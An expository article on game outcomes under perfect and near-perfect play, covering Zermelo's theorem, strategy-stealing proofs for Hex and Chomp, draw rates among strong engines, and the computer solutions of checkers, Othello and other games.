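# Game outcomes under near-perfect play by equally strong engines

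## Equal strength, perfect play and the value of a game

The result of a game between two players depends on how well each of them plays and on the game's rules, starting position and order of moves. When the players are equally strong and good enough that they rarely make mistakes, the game itself accounts for more of the result. The best chess programs draw almost every game they play against each other from balanced openings, and checkers is a proven draw when neither side errs. Some people who write about AI expect a conflict between two equally superhuman AI systems to end in a similar stalemate. Judging that idea takes some game theory, in particular the distinction between players who are equally good and players who make no mistakes.

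The theory applies most cleanly to zero-sum games with perfect information, such as chess. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. A game has perfect information if each player knows, at every turn, all the moves so far. Poker lacks it because the players hide their cards. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, noted that chess involves no chance after the players have drawn colours, and that both players see every move. He concluded that every position is one of three kinds: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. This classification is the position's game-theoretic value, and perfect play means never making a move that worsens this value for one's own side.

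The general result is called Zermelo's theorem, after the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published an article on chess in 1913. Amir and Evstigneev (2016), in *On Zermelo's theorem*, extend it from chess to any two-player game with alternating moves and a finite number of stages. In any such game, either the first player has a winning strategy, the second player has one, or both have unbeatable strategies. A strategy here is a complete plan that specifies a move for every position that could arise.

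### Working backward through a small game

The standard proof uses backward induction on the game tree, which has the starting position at its root and a branch for every legal move. The rules fix the result at the ends of the tree. If every continuation of a position has a value, the player to move picks the one that is best for her, and its value is also the value of the position. Because the tree is finite, repeating this step eventually gives the root a value. The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) sketches the proof this way, scoring a win as 2, a draw as 1 and a loss as 0.

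Nim is small enough to work out by hand. Two players take turns removing one or more matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. In this example, Ann moves first against Ben, with one pile of one match and one pile of two.

| Matches left in the piles | What the player about to move can do | Value for that player |
|---|---|---|
| none | nothing; the opponent has just taken the last match | lost |
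| 1 | take it | won |
| 2 | take both, or take one | won, by taking both |
| 1 and 1 | take either, leaving one match | lost |
| 1 and 2 | leave 2, leave 1, or leave 1 and 1 | won, by leaving 1 and 1 |

Each row uses only the rows above it. Ann wins by taking one match from the larger pile, because Ben must then take one of the two remaining matches and she takes the other. Shannon gives a shortcut that confirms this. When the pile sizes are written in binary, one above the other, the player about to move is in a lost position if every column has an even number of ones, and in a won position otherwise. Piles of one and two are 01 and 10, with a single one in each column, so Ann's position is won. Her move leaves 01 and 01, with an even number of ones in each column, so Ben's position is lost.

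Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated Zermelo's paper and found no backward induction in it; they trace the first such proof to von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book. Zermelo mainly wanted to know how many moves a player in a winning position needs to win, and he argued that it is never more than the number of positions in the game. Dénes Kőnig found a gap in this argument, and László Kalmár stated the modern theorem clearly in 1928/29. Larson (2008), in *Introduction to Zermerlo's 1913 and 1927b*, judges that the theorem follows from claims in the 1913 paper, although Zermelo's arguments for those claims are incomplete.

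Zermelo asked whether one could define the value of a chess position mathematically, without psychological notions such as a "perfect player". On his account, the value does not depend on whether any player can find the right moves. He left open whether the starting position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Schwalbe and Walker point out that one modern book wrongly credits him with showing that the first player cannot lose.

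The theorem depends on alternating moves and perfect information. In Matching Pennies, two players each turn up a coin at the same moment, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) points out that neither player has a winning strategy in such a game and that a draw is impossible.

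### Equal players and perfect players

Suppose a player meets an exact copy of itself, and the copy that moves first scores p on average, counting a win as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. If they play two games and swap sides, each copy's expected score is p in one game and 1 − p in the other, an average of one half. This holds for any p and any level of play, so two identical novices split the points evenly in the long run, as do two perfect players.

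If equally strong players are also perfect, every game between them has the same result. Shannon imagined two "mental giants" who never err. They draw colours and look at the pieces for a moment, and then one of them resigns or they agree a draw. If the value of the game is a draw, they draw every game. If it is a win for White, each player wins every game as White, and they split a match evenly. Equally strong, perfect players therefore do not necessarily draw, though people who reason from chess often assume that they do.

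Players who make mistakes lie between these cases, as the Nim game shows. Suppose that at every turn Ann and Ben each pick a legal move at random with probability e and otherwise make the best move. Ann makes the right opening move with probability 1 − 2e/3 and then wins for certain, since every later move is forced. With probability e/3 she takes the single match instead, which leaves Ben two. She then wins only if he takes one of them rather than both, which he does with probability e/2. Her remaining option, taking both matches from the larger pile, loses at once. Her chance of winning as first player is therefore 1 − 2e/3 + e²/6.

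| Chance of a random move (e) | Ann wins when she moves first | Ann's score over both sides |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 81.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 50% |
| 1% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 0% | 100% | 50% |

If the players move at random, the won position gives Ann no advantage. As their errors shrink, her results approach the game's value, while the score over both sides does not change.

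Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four, is a proven win for the first player, but only if the first disc goes in the centre column. In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) had a weak program play itself for 290 games from each of the seven opening moves. The first player won 63.1% of the games that opened in the centre, compared with 100% under perfect play. From the other six columns, where a perfect opponent would never lose, the first player won between 32.1% and 45.2%.

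A game that is a draw with best play needs a slightly different model. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) defines an error in chess as a move that worsens the value of the position for the player who makes it. Suppose the game lasts 40 moves a side, each move has the same fixed probability of being an error, and the opponent always punishes the first error and goes on to win. The game is then drawn only if all 80 moves are sound. At an error rate of 5% per move, fewer than 2% of games are drawn, and the rest are split almost evenly between wins and losses. Draws rise to 45% of games at an error rate of 1%, 92% at 0.1%, and just over 99% at 0.01%. A fixed error rate is crude, since hard positions cause more mistakes than easy ones, and real opponents often respond to an error with one of their own. But the model shows why a modest-looking gain in accuracy can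 turn a game of wins and losses into one of draws. Most games are drawn only when the error rate is low enough that a whole game usually contains no errors.

### How engines play

An engine is a program that plays a board game. In principle it could run backward induction on the whole game, but Shannon showed that chess has too many lines of play for this. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position and games of about 40 moves a side, there are some 10^120 lines, and a machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. He proposed instead that the machine look a few moves ahead and score the resulting positions with a formula called an evaluation function. His counted a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, with adjustments for weak pawns and mobility. The machine then passes the scores back up the tree exactly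 as in Nim. In his example White has three moves, Black's best replies leave them worth +1, −7 and −6, and White plays the move worth +1.

Modern engines keep this combination of search and evaluation and improve both parts. According to the documentation of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, the program searches to a depth of one half-move, then two, and so on, discarding most branches as unpromising and looking further along important ones such as checks. At depth 50, version 15.1 considered only about 1.5 moves per half-move on average. A neural network evaluates positions, and Stockfish's developers now scale the evaluation so that 1.0 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. Because the program discards over 90% of moves, it sometimes misses a short checkmate that a full search would have found. Its play is therefore near-perfect at best, with some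 remaining errors that rarely change the result.

### Elo ratings and what they leave out

Players and engines alike have Elo ratings, named after Arpad Elo, who devised the system for chess. The ratings predict the average score between two players:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Here D is the opponent's rating minus the player's own, so a player rated 50 points above the opponent has D = −50 and an expected score of about 0.57. When D = 0, the formula gives 0.5, whether both players are rated 1200 or both are rated 3600. This result shows that the players are equally strong, but not how close either is to perfect play.

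The Elo formula also treats a draw as half a win, so a score of 57 out of 100 could come from 57 wins and 43 losses or from 14 wins and 86 draws. The Stockfish documentation gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. This is a convincing result for the winner, but its 58.5% score gives it a lead of only about 60 Elo points. When nearly all games are drawn, ratings bunch together even if one engine is clearly better at avoiding the last few mistakes.

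A single rating can also be misleading at lower levels of play. Flick and colleagues played three weakened settings of Stockfish against each other. The middle setting won all 200 of its games against the lowest. The top setting scored 93.8% against the middle one but only 93.9% against the lowest, losing 18 games to it. No set of three Elo ratings reproduces those scores. So in practice, "equally strong" means equal against certain opponents and under certain conditions.

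Glickman (2025), *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, presents a rating system in which the chance of a draw depends on how strong the two players are as well as on the gap between them. The International Correspondence Chess Federation, whose players may take weeks over a move and may use engines, had an Elo-based system that could no longer distinguish between its best players, because about 95% of the games between them were draws. For two players of the same strength s, and leaving aside the advantage of the white pieces, Glickman's model reduces to a draw probability of k/(2 + k), where k = e^(b + cs) and b and c are constants. If c is positive, draws approach 100% as s grows, while the expected score stays at one half. In 149,731 correspondence games between players exactly 50 points apart, the log-odds of a draw rose steadily with the players' average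 rating and levelled off slightly at the top. Stronger correspondence players are also more likely to rely on good engines, so the data cannot separate the effect of player strength from that of engine use. The fitted curves in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) have the same shape, with draws more likely between closely matched opponents and more likely still when those opponents are strong.

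Ordinary tournament chess shows the same trend, though less sharply. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, analysed 7.67 million rated games and found a draw rate of 22% where the two players' ratings averaged 1800 and 40% where they averaged 2400. These figures include both even and uneven pairings, and human players can agree a draw while the result is still open. White's advantage also grew over this range, from 19 rating points to 36, so stronger players gained more from moving first.

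The pattern is less reliable among weak engines. When Flick and colleagues set Stockfish against itself at equal strength, draws rose from 1.1% at the lowest setting to 12.8% and then 16.2%. In a replication with different hardware and a rewritten program, the figures were 18.8%, 12.7% and 24.2%. Of the replication's 113 draws at the lowest setting, 46 ended with too few pieces left to give checkmate and 35 reached a limit on game length. These draws are hard to read as evidence of accurate play, because two players who cannot finish off a won position will also draw. A high draw rate suggests near-perfect play only if there is separate reason to think the players would have punished a mistake.

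When very strong, equal players meet in a finite game of perfect information, the result depends on the game's value and any errors they still make. The value, and how strong players must be before results reflect it, have to be determined separately for each game. Zermelo's theorem does not cover games with dice, hidden cards or a third player, and in these games equal players may keep winning and losing however well they play. Conflict between AI systems may have no fixed list of legal moves and no agreed end, and the two sides' interests may not be strictly opposed, so it is not obvious that there is a value for equally capable systems to converge on.

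## Theorems that say who should win

Most games people play have far too many positions for backward induction, but for some, a short argument about the rules settles who wins under perfect play. The best-known case is Hex. Two players take turns placing stones of their own colour on a rhombus-shaped board of hexagonal cells. One tries to connect the left and right sides with an unbroken chain, and the other tries to connect the top and bottom. Stones never move or leave the board.

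### Stealing a strategy in Hex

The mathematician John Nash proved that the first player can always win at Hex. *On the Complexity of Connection Games* (2016) gives his full argument, which begins with the fact that the game has no draws. Ludicum, a website about abstract games, explains this by comparing the white stones on a full board to water and the black stones to land. Either the water flows from one of White's sides to the other, or land connects Black's sides and blocks it. Silva (2007) proves rigorously that draws are impossible, using induction and removing the outer rows and columns to reduce each board to a smaller one.

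Hex is a finite game in which the players alternate turns and both see everything, and it cannot end in a draw, so by Zermelo's theorem one of the two players has a winning strategy. Suppose it is the second player. The first player can then place her first stone anywhere, ignore it, and follow the second player's winning strategy herself, with the board reflected across its diagonal so that she connects her own two sides. If the strategy requires a move where her extra stone already stands, she places another stone anywhere and carries on.

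The extra stone cannot hurt the first player. The strategy guarantees a winning chain made from the stones it prescribes, and she has all of those plus one more. Her opponent has exactly the stones he would have had without the extra one. So the first player would also have a winning strategy, which is impossible because both players cannot have one in the same game. The second player therefore has no winning strategy, so the first player must have one.

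### Chomp

In Chomp, the players share a rectangular chocolate bar whose lower-left square is poisoned. On each turn a player picks a square and eats it along with everything above it and to its right, and whoever eats the poisoned square loses. *About this book*, Larsson's (2017) introduction to a volume on combinatorial games, gives the usual proof that the first player wins. The first player can begin by eating only the upper-right corner. If that move doesn't win, the second player has a winning reply. But the same bite would also have removed the corner if made first, so the first player could have won by opening with it.

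A bar of three squares by three illustrates the second case. If the first player eats only the top right corner, the second can eat the middle square and everything above and to the right of it, leaving the left column and the bottom row. These two arms are equally long, so he copies each of her bites on the other arm until only the poison remains for her. Eating the corner was a losing move, and she should have opened with the middle square. Larsson notes that opening with the square diagonally next to the poison wins on every square bar larger than one by one.

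Wasting a move is safe in Hex but can lose the game in Chomp. The proof that the first player can win Chomp needs only one opening move whose effect is part of every other opening move. Two-pile Nim has no such move, because taking a match from one pile does nothing to the other. When each pile has one match, the first player loses.

### What the argument requires

*Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) states the conditions under which the strategy-stealing argument holds for games like Hex. Two players take turns claiming items, such as the cells of a board, from a finite collection. Each player has a list of winning sets, and the first to claim every item in one of their own sets wins. If the items run out first, the game is a draw. The game is symmetric if relabelling the items turns one player's list into the other's, as reflecting the board does in Hex.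 In every symmetric game of this kind, the second player has no winning strategy. If draws are also impossible, the first player has a winning strategy.

When the players have different goals, one of them can win whether moving first or second. For example, if Ann needs to claim either one of two cells and Ben needs both, Ann wins even if Ben moves first. *A unified convention for achievement positional games* (2025) proves that moving first is still never a disadvantage when the players' winning sets differ. There are three possible results for each choice of starter, which makes nine conceivable combinations, and the theorem rules out the three in which a player would do better by moving second. But the benefit of moving first may be too small to make up for a worse goal or position, so the theorem does not determine who wins from a Hex board that already has stones on it.

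The argument also fails where an extra move can do harm. In chess, an endgame may come down to a king and one pawn on each side, with the pawns blocking each other and each king standing next to both. In some of these positions, whoever has to move must give up her pawn and then loses the game, a situation called zugzwang. To steal a winning strategy from Black, White would first have to waste a move, and the rules don't guarantee that a harmless one exists. No strategy-stealing proof therefore rules out a forced win for Black. Game results support White's advantage well, but, as Larsson points out, it has no mathematical proof.

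Go players may pass, which restores part of the argument. Suppose the second player gets no compensation points and has a winning strategy. The first player passes. If the second player also passes, the game ends in a tie on an empty board, so his strategy did not win. If he places a stone, he becomes the player who moved first, and the original first player can use the supposed winning strategy against him. The first player can therefore at least tie. The proof does not apply to professional and engine games, which include compensation, called komi.

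The strategy-stealing argument also fails, less obviously, when the goal of a game is reversed. *Transitive Avoidance Games* (Johnson, Leader and Walters, 2016) studies games in which the first player to complete a listed set loses. It shows that for every board size that is neither a prime number nor a power of 2, there is such a game in which the first player can force a win, even though all points of the board look alike and moving first would seem to be a burden. The second player could try to ignore the opening move and play as if he were first, but the stolen strategy may eventually call for the point his opponent has already taken, and any other point he takes instead may help to complete a losing set.

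### When a draw is possible

Tic-tac-toe is symmetric and extra marks never hurt, but it has draws, so strategy-stealing shows only that the first player can avoid losing. Proving that such a game is a draw also requires showing that the second player can avoid losing. The simplest way is a pairing strategy. The second player divides cells into pairs so that every line contains both cells of some pair, and whenever the first player takes one cell of a pair, the second player takes the other. The first player can then never complete a line.

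Two cells share at most one line, so each line needs a pair of its own. The ordinary board has eight lines and would need 16 cells, but it has only nine, so the draw there has to be proved by checking cases. A board of five by five, on which a player needs five in a row, has 12 lines and 25 cells, which is just enough. In this pairing, cells with the same number belong together:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
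|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 11 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 12 |
| **2** | 6 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| **3** | 3 | 7 | – | 9 | 3 |
| **4** | 6 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| **5** | 12 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 11 |

If the first player takes the unpaired centre, the second player may play anywhere. If he later needs a cell he already holds, he again plays anywhere. Pairing rules out a forced win for the first player and strategy-stealing rules out one for the second, so the five-by-five game is a draw. The proof requires no search of the game tree.

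On other boards, the rules make a draw impossible. *Positional Games* (2014) describes a game in which players claim the lines joining a set of points, and the first to own every line within some group of a given size wins. This game cannot end in a draw if there are enough points, and six are enough when the goal is a triangle. Five lines meet at each point, so once all the lines are claimed, one player owns at least three of the five at any given point. If she also owns a line between the far ends of two of those three, she has a triangle. Otherwise, her opponent owns all three lines between the far ends, and they form a triangle. Since a draw is impossible, strategy-stealing shows that the first player wins. Similarly, for any line length, tic-tac-toe cannot end in a draw on a board with enough dimensions. Changing only the size of the board can therefore change a game's value from a draw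 to a first-player win.

### A proven winner with no known winning move

Nash's proof shows that some first move wins in Hex, but not which one. Bodwin and Grossman asked whether this is a weakness of the proof or whether winning moves really are hard to find. They showed that finding one is PSPACE-hard for symmetric games in general. This means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, including some with no known fast method. The result holds even if both players have the same winning sets and draws are impossible.

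In games like Chomp, finding a winning move can be PSPACE-hard even when the first player is known to win. In these games, taking an item also removes everything below it in some ordering. Suppose we add one new item below all the others in any such game, so that every move removes it. By the Chomp argument, the first player wins the enlarged game. If she takes only the new item, her opponent must start the original game, so this move wins exactly when the original game is a loss for whoever starts. A program that could always find a winning move in the enlarged game would therefore also reveal who wins the original one, which is already known to be PSPACE-hard to determine.

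This result concerns whole families of games, so it does not show that Hex is hard from an empty board, and a skilled player might win while avoiding the hard positions. Still, Larsson reports that no rigorous general method exists even for Chomp bars with three rows, although a technique borrowed from physics estimates where the winning first move lies.

Two strong players may not reach the result that a theorem proves for perfect play, and Bodwin and Grossman describe a game in which they would probably reach the opposite one. The first player publishes a circuit that accepts or rejects each input. The second player wins if he names an input that it accepts. If he fails, the first player gets one try, and the second player wins if she fails too. With unlimited computing power, the second player always wins, because he can find an accepted input if there is one, and if there is none, his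 opponent cannot name one either. With limited computing power, the first player can pick a secret input, run it through a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse, and publish a circuit that accepts only inputs giving the same output. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, the second player cannot find such an input, and the first player wins by revealing hers.

More computing power for both sides may not save the second player from losing, since the first player can respond with a larger circuit. The proven result eventually returns only if the circuit's size stays fixed. Bodwin and Grossman note that in Hex an extra stone never hurts, so players of limited ability also do better to move first, whereas in Chomp a wrong first move can lose the game.

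Weaker players can also miss a draw. Picaria, a relative of tic-tac-toe, is a proven draw, but Larsson recalls playing hundreds of games of it as a child, and every one had a winner.

### Are most games first-player wins?

The mathematician David Singmaster made a much broader claim in two articles, published in 1981 and 1982. According to Larsson's summary, he proved that almost no combinatorial game, meaning a two-player game without chance or hidden information, is a second-player win. Fraenkel and Zusman give the intuition in *A New Heap Game*. A position is lost for the player to move only if every available move is bad, so a single good move is enough to win. In the game they study, played with three or more heaps of tokens, the share of lost positions shrinks towards zero as the heaps grow.

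The meaning of "almost all" depends on how one counts games. One natural count, which may differ from Singmaster's, covers impartial games, in which both players have the same moves available and a player who cannot move loses. *Ordinal Sums with Substitution of Impartial Games* (2026) identifies each game with the set of games that one move can lead to. Each game that ends within four moves is therefore a set of games that end within three. There are 16 games that end within three moves, so 2^16, or 65,536, end within four. The second player wins when the set contains none of the four games ending within three moves that are lost for the player to move, which is true of 2^12, or 4,096, of the 65,536 games.

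| Longest possible game | Number of games | Second-player wins | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 moves | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 moves | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| 4 moves | 65,536 | 4,096 | 6.25% |
| 5 moves | 2^65,536 | 2^61,440 | 1 in 2^4,096 |

By this count, "almost all" means that the share of first-player wins approaches 100% as the permitted length grows. This happens because a typical long game has an enormous number of possible moves, and the first player needs only one winning move.

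This is a poor guide to games that people play, because the count gives equal weight to every possible set of moves, and nearly all of these sets follow no rule that anyone could write down or learn. It also leaves out draws, which chess and checkers allow. Designers choose rules and starting positions for a purpose, and a game that the first player obviously wins tends not to last. They can also deliberately build a game that the second player wins, such as Larsson's example, Twenty-One, in which players start from 21 and alternately subtract 1 or 2. The second player wins by bringing the total subtracted in each round to 3, which reaches zero after seven rounds.

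### The pie rule

Hex players commonly offset the first player's advantage with the pie rule, or swap rule, which works like letting one person cut a pie and the other choose a piece. After the first stone, the second player may continue normally or take over that stone. According to *The game of Hex*, a University of Edinburgh page, this encourages the first player to choose a moderately strong opening, since her opponent would take a very strong one.

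The swap rule would not balance the game between perfect players. After the first stone, one of the two sides has a winning strategy, and the second player can always pick that side. Mancala World, a wiki on mancala games, also notes that the rule technically turns a first-player win into a second-player win. Nash's argument cannot reverse this, because the game is no longer symmetric when only the second player may swap.

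The pie rule therefore makes games even only while players cannot tell which side of a moderate opening is winning. As they approach perfect play, fewer openings remain uncertain, and the chooser's advantage grows until he wins every game. But in a game with draws, if at least one opening leads to a drawn position, the first player can choose it, and perfect players will then draw every time.

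## Games solved by computation

Nash's proof shows who wins Hex but does not give a winning move. Most games have no known proof of this kind, so their values have to be computed. Researchers distinguish three levels of solution. An ultra-weak solution proves the value of the starting position but may not include a strategy that achieves it. Large Hex boards are the usual example. A weak solution adds a strategy for each side that secures this value from the starting position, whatever the opponent does, using a reasonable amount of computing. A strong solution gives the value and the best play for every position that can arise, including those reached only through mistakes.

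A player who follows a weak solution always gets at least the value of the starting position but may not play perfectly. If the starting position is a draw and the opponent blunders into a lost position, the weak solution need not include the winning moves.

Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly solved*, proposes a level between weak and strong solutions that covers every position that can arise while at least one player makes no mistakes. The paper compares the computation each level requires in Othello, in which players place discs on a square board and flip any opposing discs that they trap in a line between two of their own. On a 6×6 board, smaller than the standard 8×8, the weak solution required searching about 1.3 billion positions and the semi-strong one about 43 billion. Both counts exclude side searches that chose which move to try first. A strong solution by brute force would start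 from a full list of reachable positions. Takizawa's list had passed 4.4 trillion positions, all with at most 25 of the 36 squares filled, when the storage ran out.

### The checkers proof

The best-known solved game is checkers, which has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. According to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*, Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, set out to solve the game in 1989. He soon found it too large and tried instead to beat Marion Tinsley, a champion who had lost only three tournament games since 1950. Schaeffer's program, Chinook, won two games of their 1992 match but lost the match. In the 1994 rematch, the two drew six games before Tinsley withdrew because of illness. By 1996 Chinook was stronger than any human player, but this did not establish the result of perfect play. Schaeffer's team returned to the proof in 2001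 and completed it on April 27, 2007, showing that checkers is a draw when both sides play perfectly.

The proof has two halves that meet in the middle. The first works backward from the end of the game. A side that owns the only piece left on the board has won, so a program starts by marking as wins all two-piece positions in which the player to move can capture. It then marks as losses the positions in which every move leads to a win for the opponent, and as wins those in which some move leaves the opponent in a lost position. It repeats these steps until it finds no new wins or losses. The remaining positions are draws, because neither side can force a win. The program then treats three-piece positions the same way, using the two-piece results, and so on.

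The team computed databases covering all 3.9 × 10^13 checkers positions with ten pieces or fewer and compressed them into 237 gigabytes. It had finished the databases for up to eight pieces in 1996, after seven years, but recomputed them in a month in 2001. Because checkers players must capture whenever they can, pieces leave the board quickly and games soon reach a position in the databases.

The second half works forward from the start. One program kept the unfinished proof as a tree and used proof numbers to choose which unsettled position to work on next. A position's proof number is a lower bound on how many further positions the program must settle to prove the desired result. If the side the proof favours is to move, one good move is enough, so the position's proof number is the smallest among its continuations. If the opponent is to move, the proof has to deal with every reply, so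 the position's proof number is the sum of its continuations' proof numbers.

Suppose the program has to show that Black can at least draw, and Black has two possible moves. After the first, White has three replies, all unsettled, which gives a proof number of 3. After the second, White has one forced reply, which gives a proof number of 1. The program works on the second move and goes back to the first only if the second turns out to be harder to prove than it first appeared.

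Chinook searched each chosen position for about 15 seconds, and if this produced no proof, a second program based on proof numbers searched it for about 100 seconds more. Chinook also gave each unsettled position a score. At first the team treated any position with a sufficiently lopsided score as won, which let them complete an outline of the proof quickly. They then raised the threshold in steps until only proven wins counted.

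### Why nineteen openings were enough

Tournament organisers usually choose the first three moves of a checkers game at random, from about 300 possible sequences. Schaeffer's team had to solve only 19 of them. Black moves first and has seven possible opening moves. To prove that Black can draw, the team needed only one move that secures at least a draw, and chose the one from square 9 to square 13. White has seven replies to it, and for each the proof gives one Black answer that secures at least a draw. One of these seven openings also shows that White can hold Black to a draw after this first move.

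The proof must also rule out a Black win after each of the other six moves. One good White reply to each is enough. Against five of them, White's reply forces a particular capture, so each adds one opening to check. Against the last, 12–16, Black has seven answers to the reply the team chose, and the proof has to cover all seven. A different White reply would have left only one opening to check, but the team avoided it because human analysts thought that line was winning for Black.

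The same reduction applies at every level of the game tree. A game that lasts six moves, three by each player, with ten choices at each move, has a million lines of play. To show that the first player can at least draw, a program needs one good move for her at each turn and all ten of her opponent's replies, which gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 lines. Showing the same for the second player takes another 1,000. The program can therefore prove the draw with about 2,000 lines, provided that it tries the right moves first.

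In checkers, the forward search examined roughly 10^14 positions and the databases hold another 3.9 × 10^13, together fewer than one in a million of the game's positions. Many of the others cannot arise from the starting position, and many more could arise only if a player following the proof departed from it.

### How well the checkers result has been checked

The team tested its databases for consistency and reported independent verification of some computations, though not the whole proof. It also compared the main lines by hand with human analysis and found mistakes only in the human analysis. It stored only the top of the proof tree, about 10^7 positions, because storing every line down to the databases would have taken tens of terabytes. Anyone who follows a line past the stored part has to wait about two minutes while the solver recomputes the rest. Jaap van den Herik, a computer scientist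 at Maastricht University who had seen the details, told Scientific American that the result was "close to 100 percent" certain.

Schaeffer's team argued that a single wrong value 40 half-moves deep would almost certainly not change the result, since the error would have to carry through every choice between there and the starting position. This argument is weaker for a bug that affects many positions in the same way. Repetition could have caused such a bug, because whether a position is a draw can depend on the moves that led to it. The team developed an improved algorithm to handle repetition.

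### The Othello claim

In 2007, Schaeffer and his colleagues expected Othello to be the next popular game solved. Takizawa announced a weak solution of the full eight-by-eight game in *Othello is Solved* (2023), and the result is again a draw under perfect play.

Othello has about 10^28 positions, and a normal game fills the 60 empty squares one at a time. Takizawa first listed the 2,958,551 distinct positions that can arise after ten moves and estimated the value of each with Edax, an existing Othello engine. He then picked 2,587 of them such that, if the estimates were correct, the starting position had to be a draw. To prove these estimates, his program searched 14 moves further, to positions with 36 empty squares, and Edax searched those to the end of the game. Whenever a result contradicted an estimate, the program selected more positions to solve, and it continued until the draw was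 proved. The proof needed about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. By Edax's count, it searched about 1.5 × 10^18 positions, or one for every seven billion in the game.

Yamana (2024) warned that Takizawa's Othello paper had not yet been peer reviewed or replicated, in *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか*, an explanatory article in a Japanese computing magazine. Takizawa accepts that a hardware fault could have caused an error but thinks it very unlikely to change the result. He released his code and data so that others can recompute any part of it.

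The closest thing to an outside review came from a chess programming forum, in a thread titled *Othello is solved (weakly)* (2023). One participant worried that Takizawa's changes to Edax might have let it skip lines that a proof must examine. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, read the modified code and approved it. He said the change affects only how quickly the program finds the answer, and that Edax switches off its risky shortcuts when it solves a position exactly. This supports the method, but Delorme did not repeat the computation. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) lists Othello as weakly solved alongside checkers, which shows that some researchers accept the claim but adds no evidence for it. The result is probably right, since the method appears sound and expert players already expected a draw, but it is supported by less evidence than the checkers proof.

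### Values of the solved games

Several games in the table below may be unfamiliar. In Gomoku, players try to get five stones in a row on a 15-by-15 board. In Nine Men's Morris, they place and slide pieces along lines, removing an opposing piece whenever they form a row of three. Morabaraba is a similar game. In Awari, players sow and capture seeds. Pentago players also try to get five in a row, but they rotate a quarter of the board after each move. In losing chess, a player wins by getting rid of all her pieces, and captures are compulsory.

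| Game | Value | Year | Kind of solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, 7 columns by 6 rows | first player wins | 1988 | weak, later strong |
| Othello, 6 × 6 | second player wins | 1993 | weak, later semi-strong |
| Gomoku, 15 × 15 | first player wins | 1994 | weak |
| Nine Men's Morris | draw | 1995 | weak, later strong |
| Awari | draw | 2002 | strong |
| Go, 5 × 5 | first player wins | 2003 | weak |
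| Checkers | draw | 2007 | weak |
| Connect Four, 6 × 6 | second player wins | by 2008 | weak, later strong |
| Hex, up to 8 × 8 | first player wins | by 2009 | weak, for every opening stone |
| Morabaraba | first player wins | 2014 | strong |
| Pentago | first player wins | 2014 | strong |
| Losing chess | first player wins | 2016 | weak |
| Othello, 8 × 8 | draw | 2023 | weak; unreviewed as of early 2024 |

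Work on these games continues after their value is known. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, produced a complete table of Connect Four positions in 47 hours on a single processor core. The table stores sets of positions as compressed logical formulas instead of listing them one by one, which reduces its size to 89.6 gigabytes. Against the best defence, the first player wins with the 41st disc on a board that holds 42. For 7 × 7 Hex, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) uses a solver that finds the exact value of most positions in under a minute on average, so a complete table is unnecessary. *Collapsi is strongly solved* (2025) describes a program that solved all 15,765,750 possible deals of a card game in 92 minutes.

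Newer solutions can also be easier to check. *The square achievement game on n × n boards* (2026) shows that the first player can always complete a square first on a 5 × 5 grid. The winning strategy is a table of moves, which a formally verified program checked against every possible reply.

### What the table can and cannot support

Games with almost the same rules can have different values. Connect Four is a first-player win with seven columns and a second-player win with six. *God numbers for Graphs, Games and Groups* (2026) reports that the first player wins on the six-by-six board if players may use any empty cell instead of dropping discs to the bottom. Nine Men's Morris is a draw. Morabaraba adds diagonal lines to the board and gives each player twelve pieces instead of nine, and *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) found that it is a first-player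 win in 49 moves.

The rule about repetition can change the value of a Go board. Go needs such a rule to prevent endless cycles of capture and recapture. The basic ko rule bans only an immediate recapture, whereas positional superko, which is part of the Chinese rules, bans any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) reports that the first player wins by 12 points on the four-by-seven board under superko, compared with 28 points in earlier solutions using basic ko. Among the boards whose value is known under both rules, only this one and the two-by-two board differ. Kharma and Schintke also note that earlier programmers did not release the solvers behind their results for empty Go boards, so nobody can reproduce those runs exactly.

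Results on small boards also may not hold on larger ones. *The transversal achievement game on a square grid* (2026) studies a game in which players claim cells of a grid and try to be first to own a set with exactly one cell in each row and each column. The game has been proved to be a draw on boards of two by two and three by three, and a first-player win on every larger board. Nobody has such a proof for chess or Go. Theorems like strategy-stealing rule out certain results for certain kinds of game, but beyond that, nobody knows how to predict a game's value from its rules.

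The list is also a poor sample of games in general, because researchers solved the ones they could. Nine Men's Morris has about 10^11 positions, Awari 10^12 and Connect Four 10^14, compared with between 10^40 and 10^50 for chess. Gomoku is much larger than the first three, but the first player can win with a series of threats that each leave the opponent few sensible replies, so the proof has to examine relatively few lines. A large game with a forced win of this kind is easier to solve than an equally large game without one, so first-player wins may be more common among solved games than among games in general.

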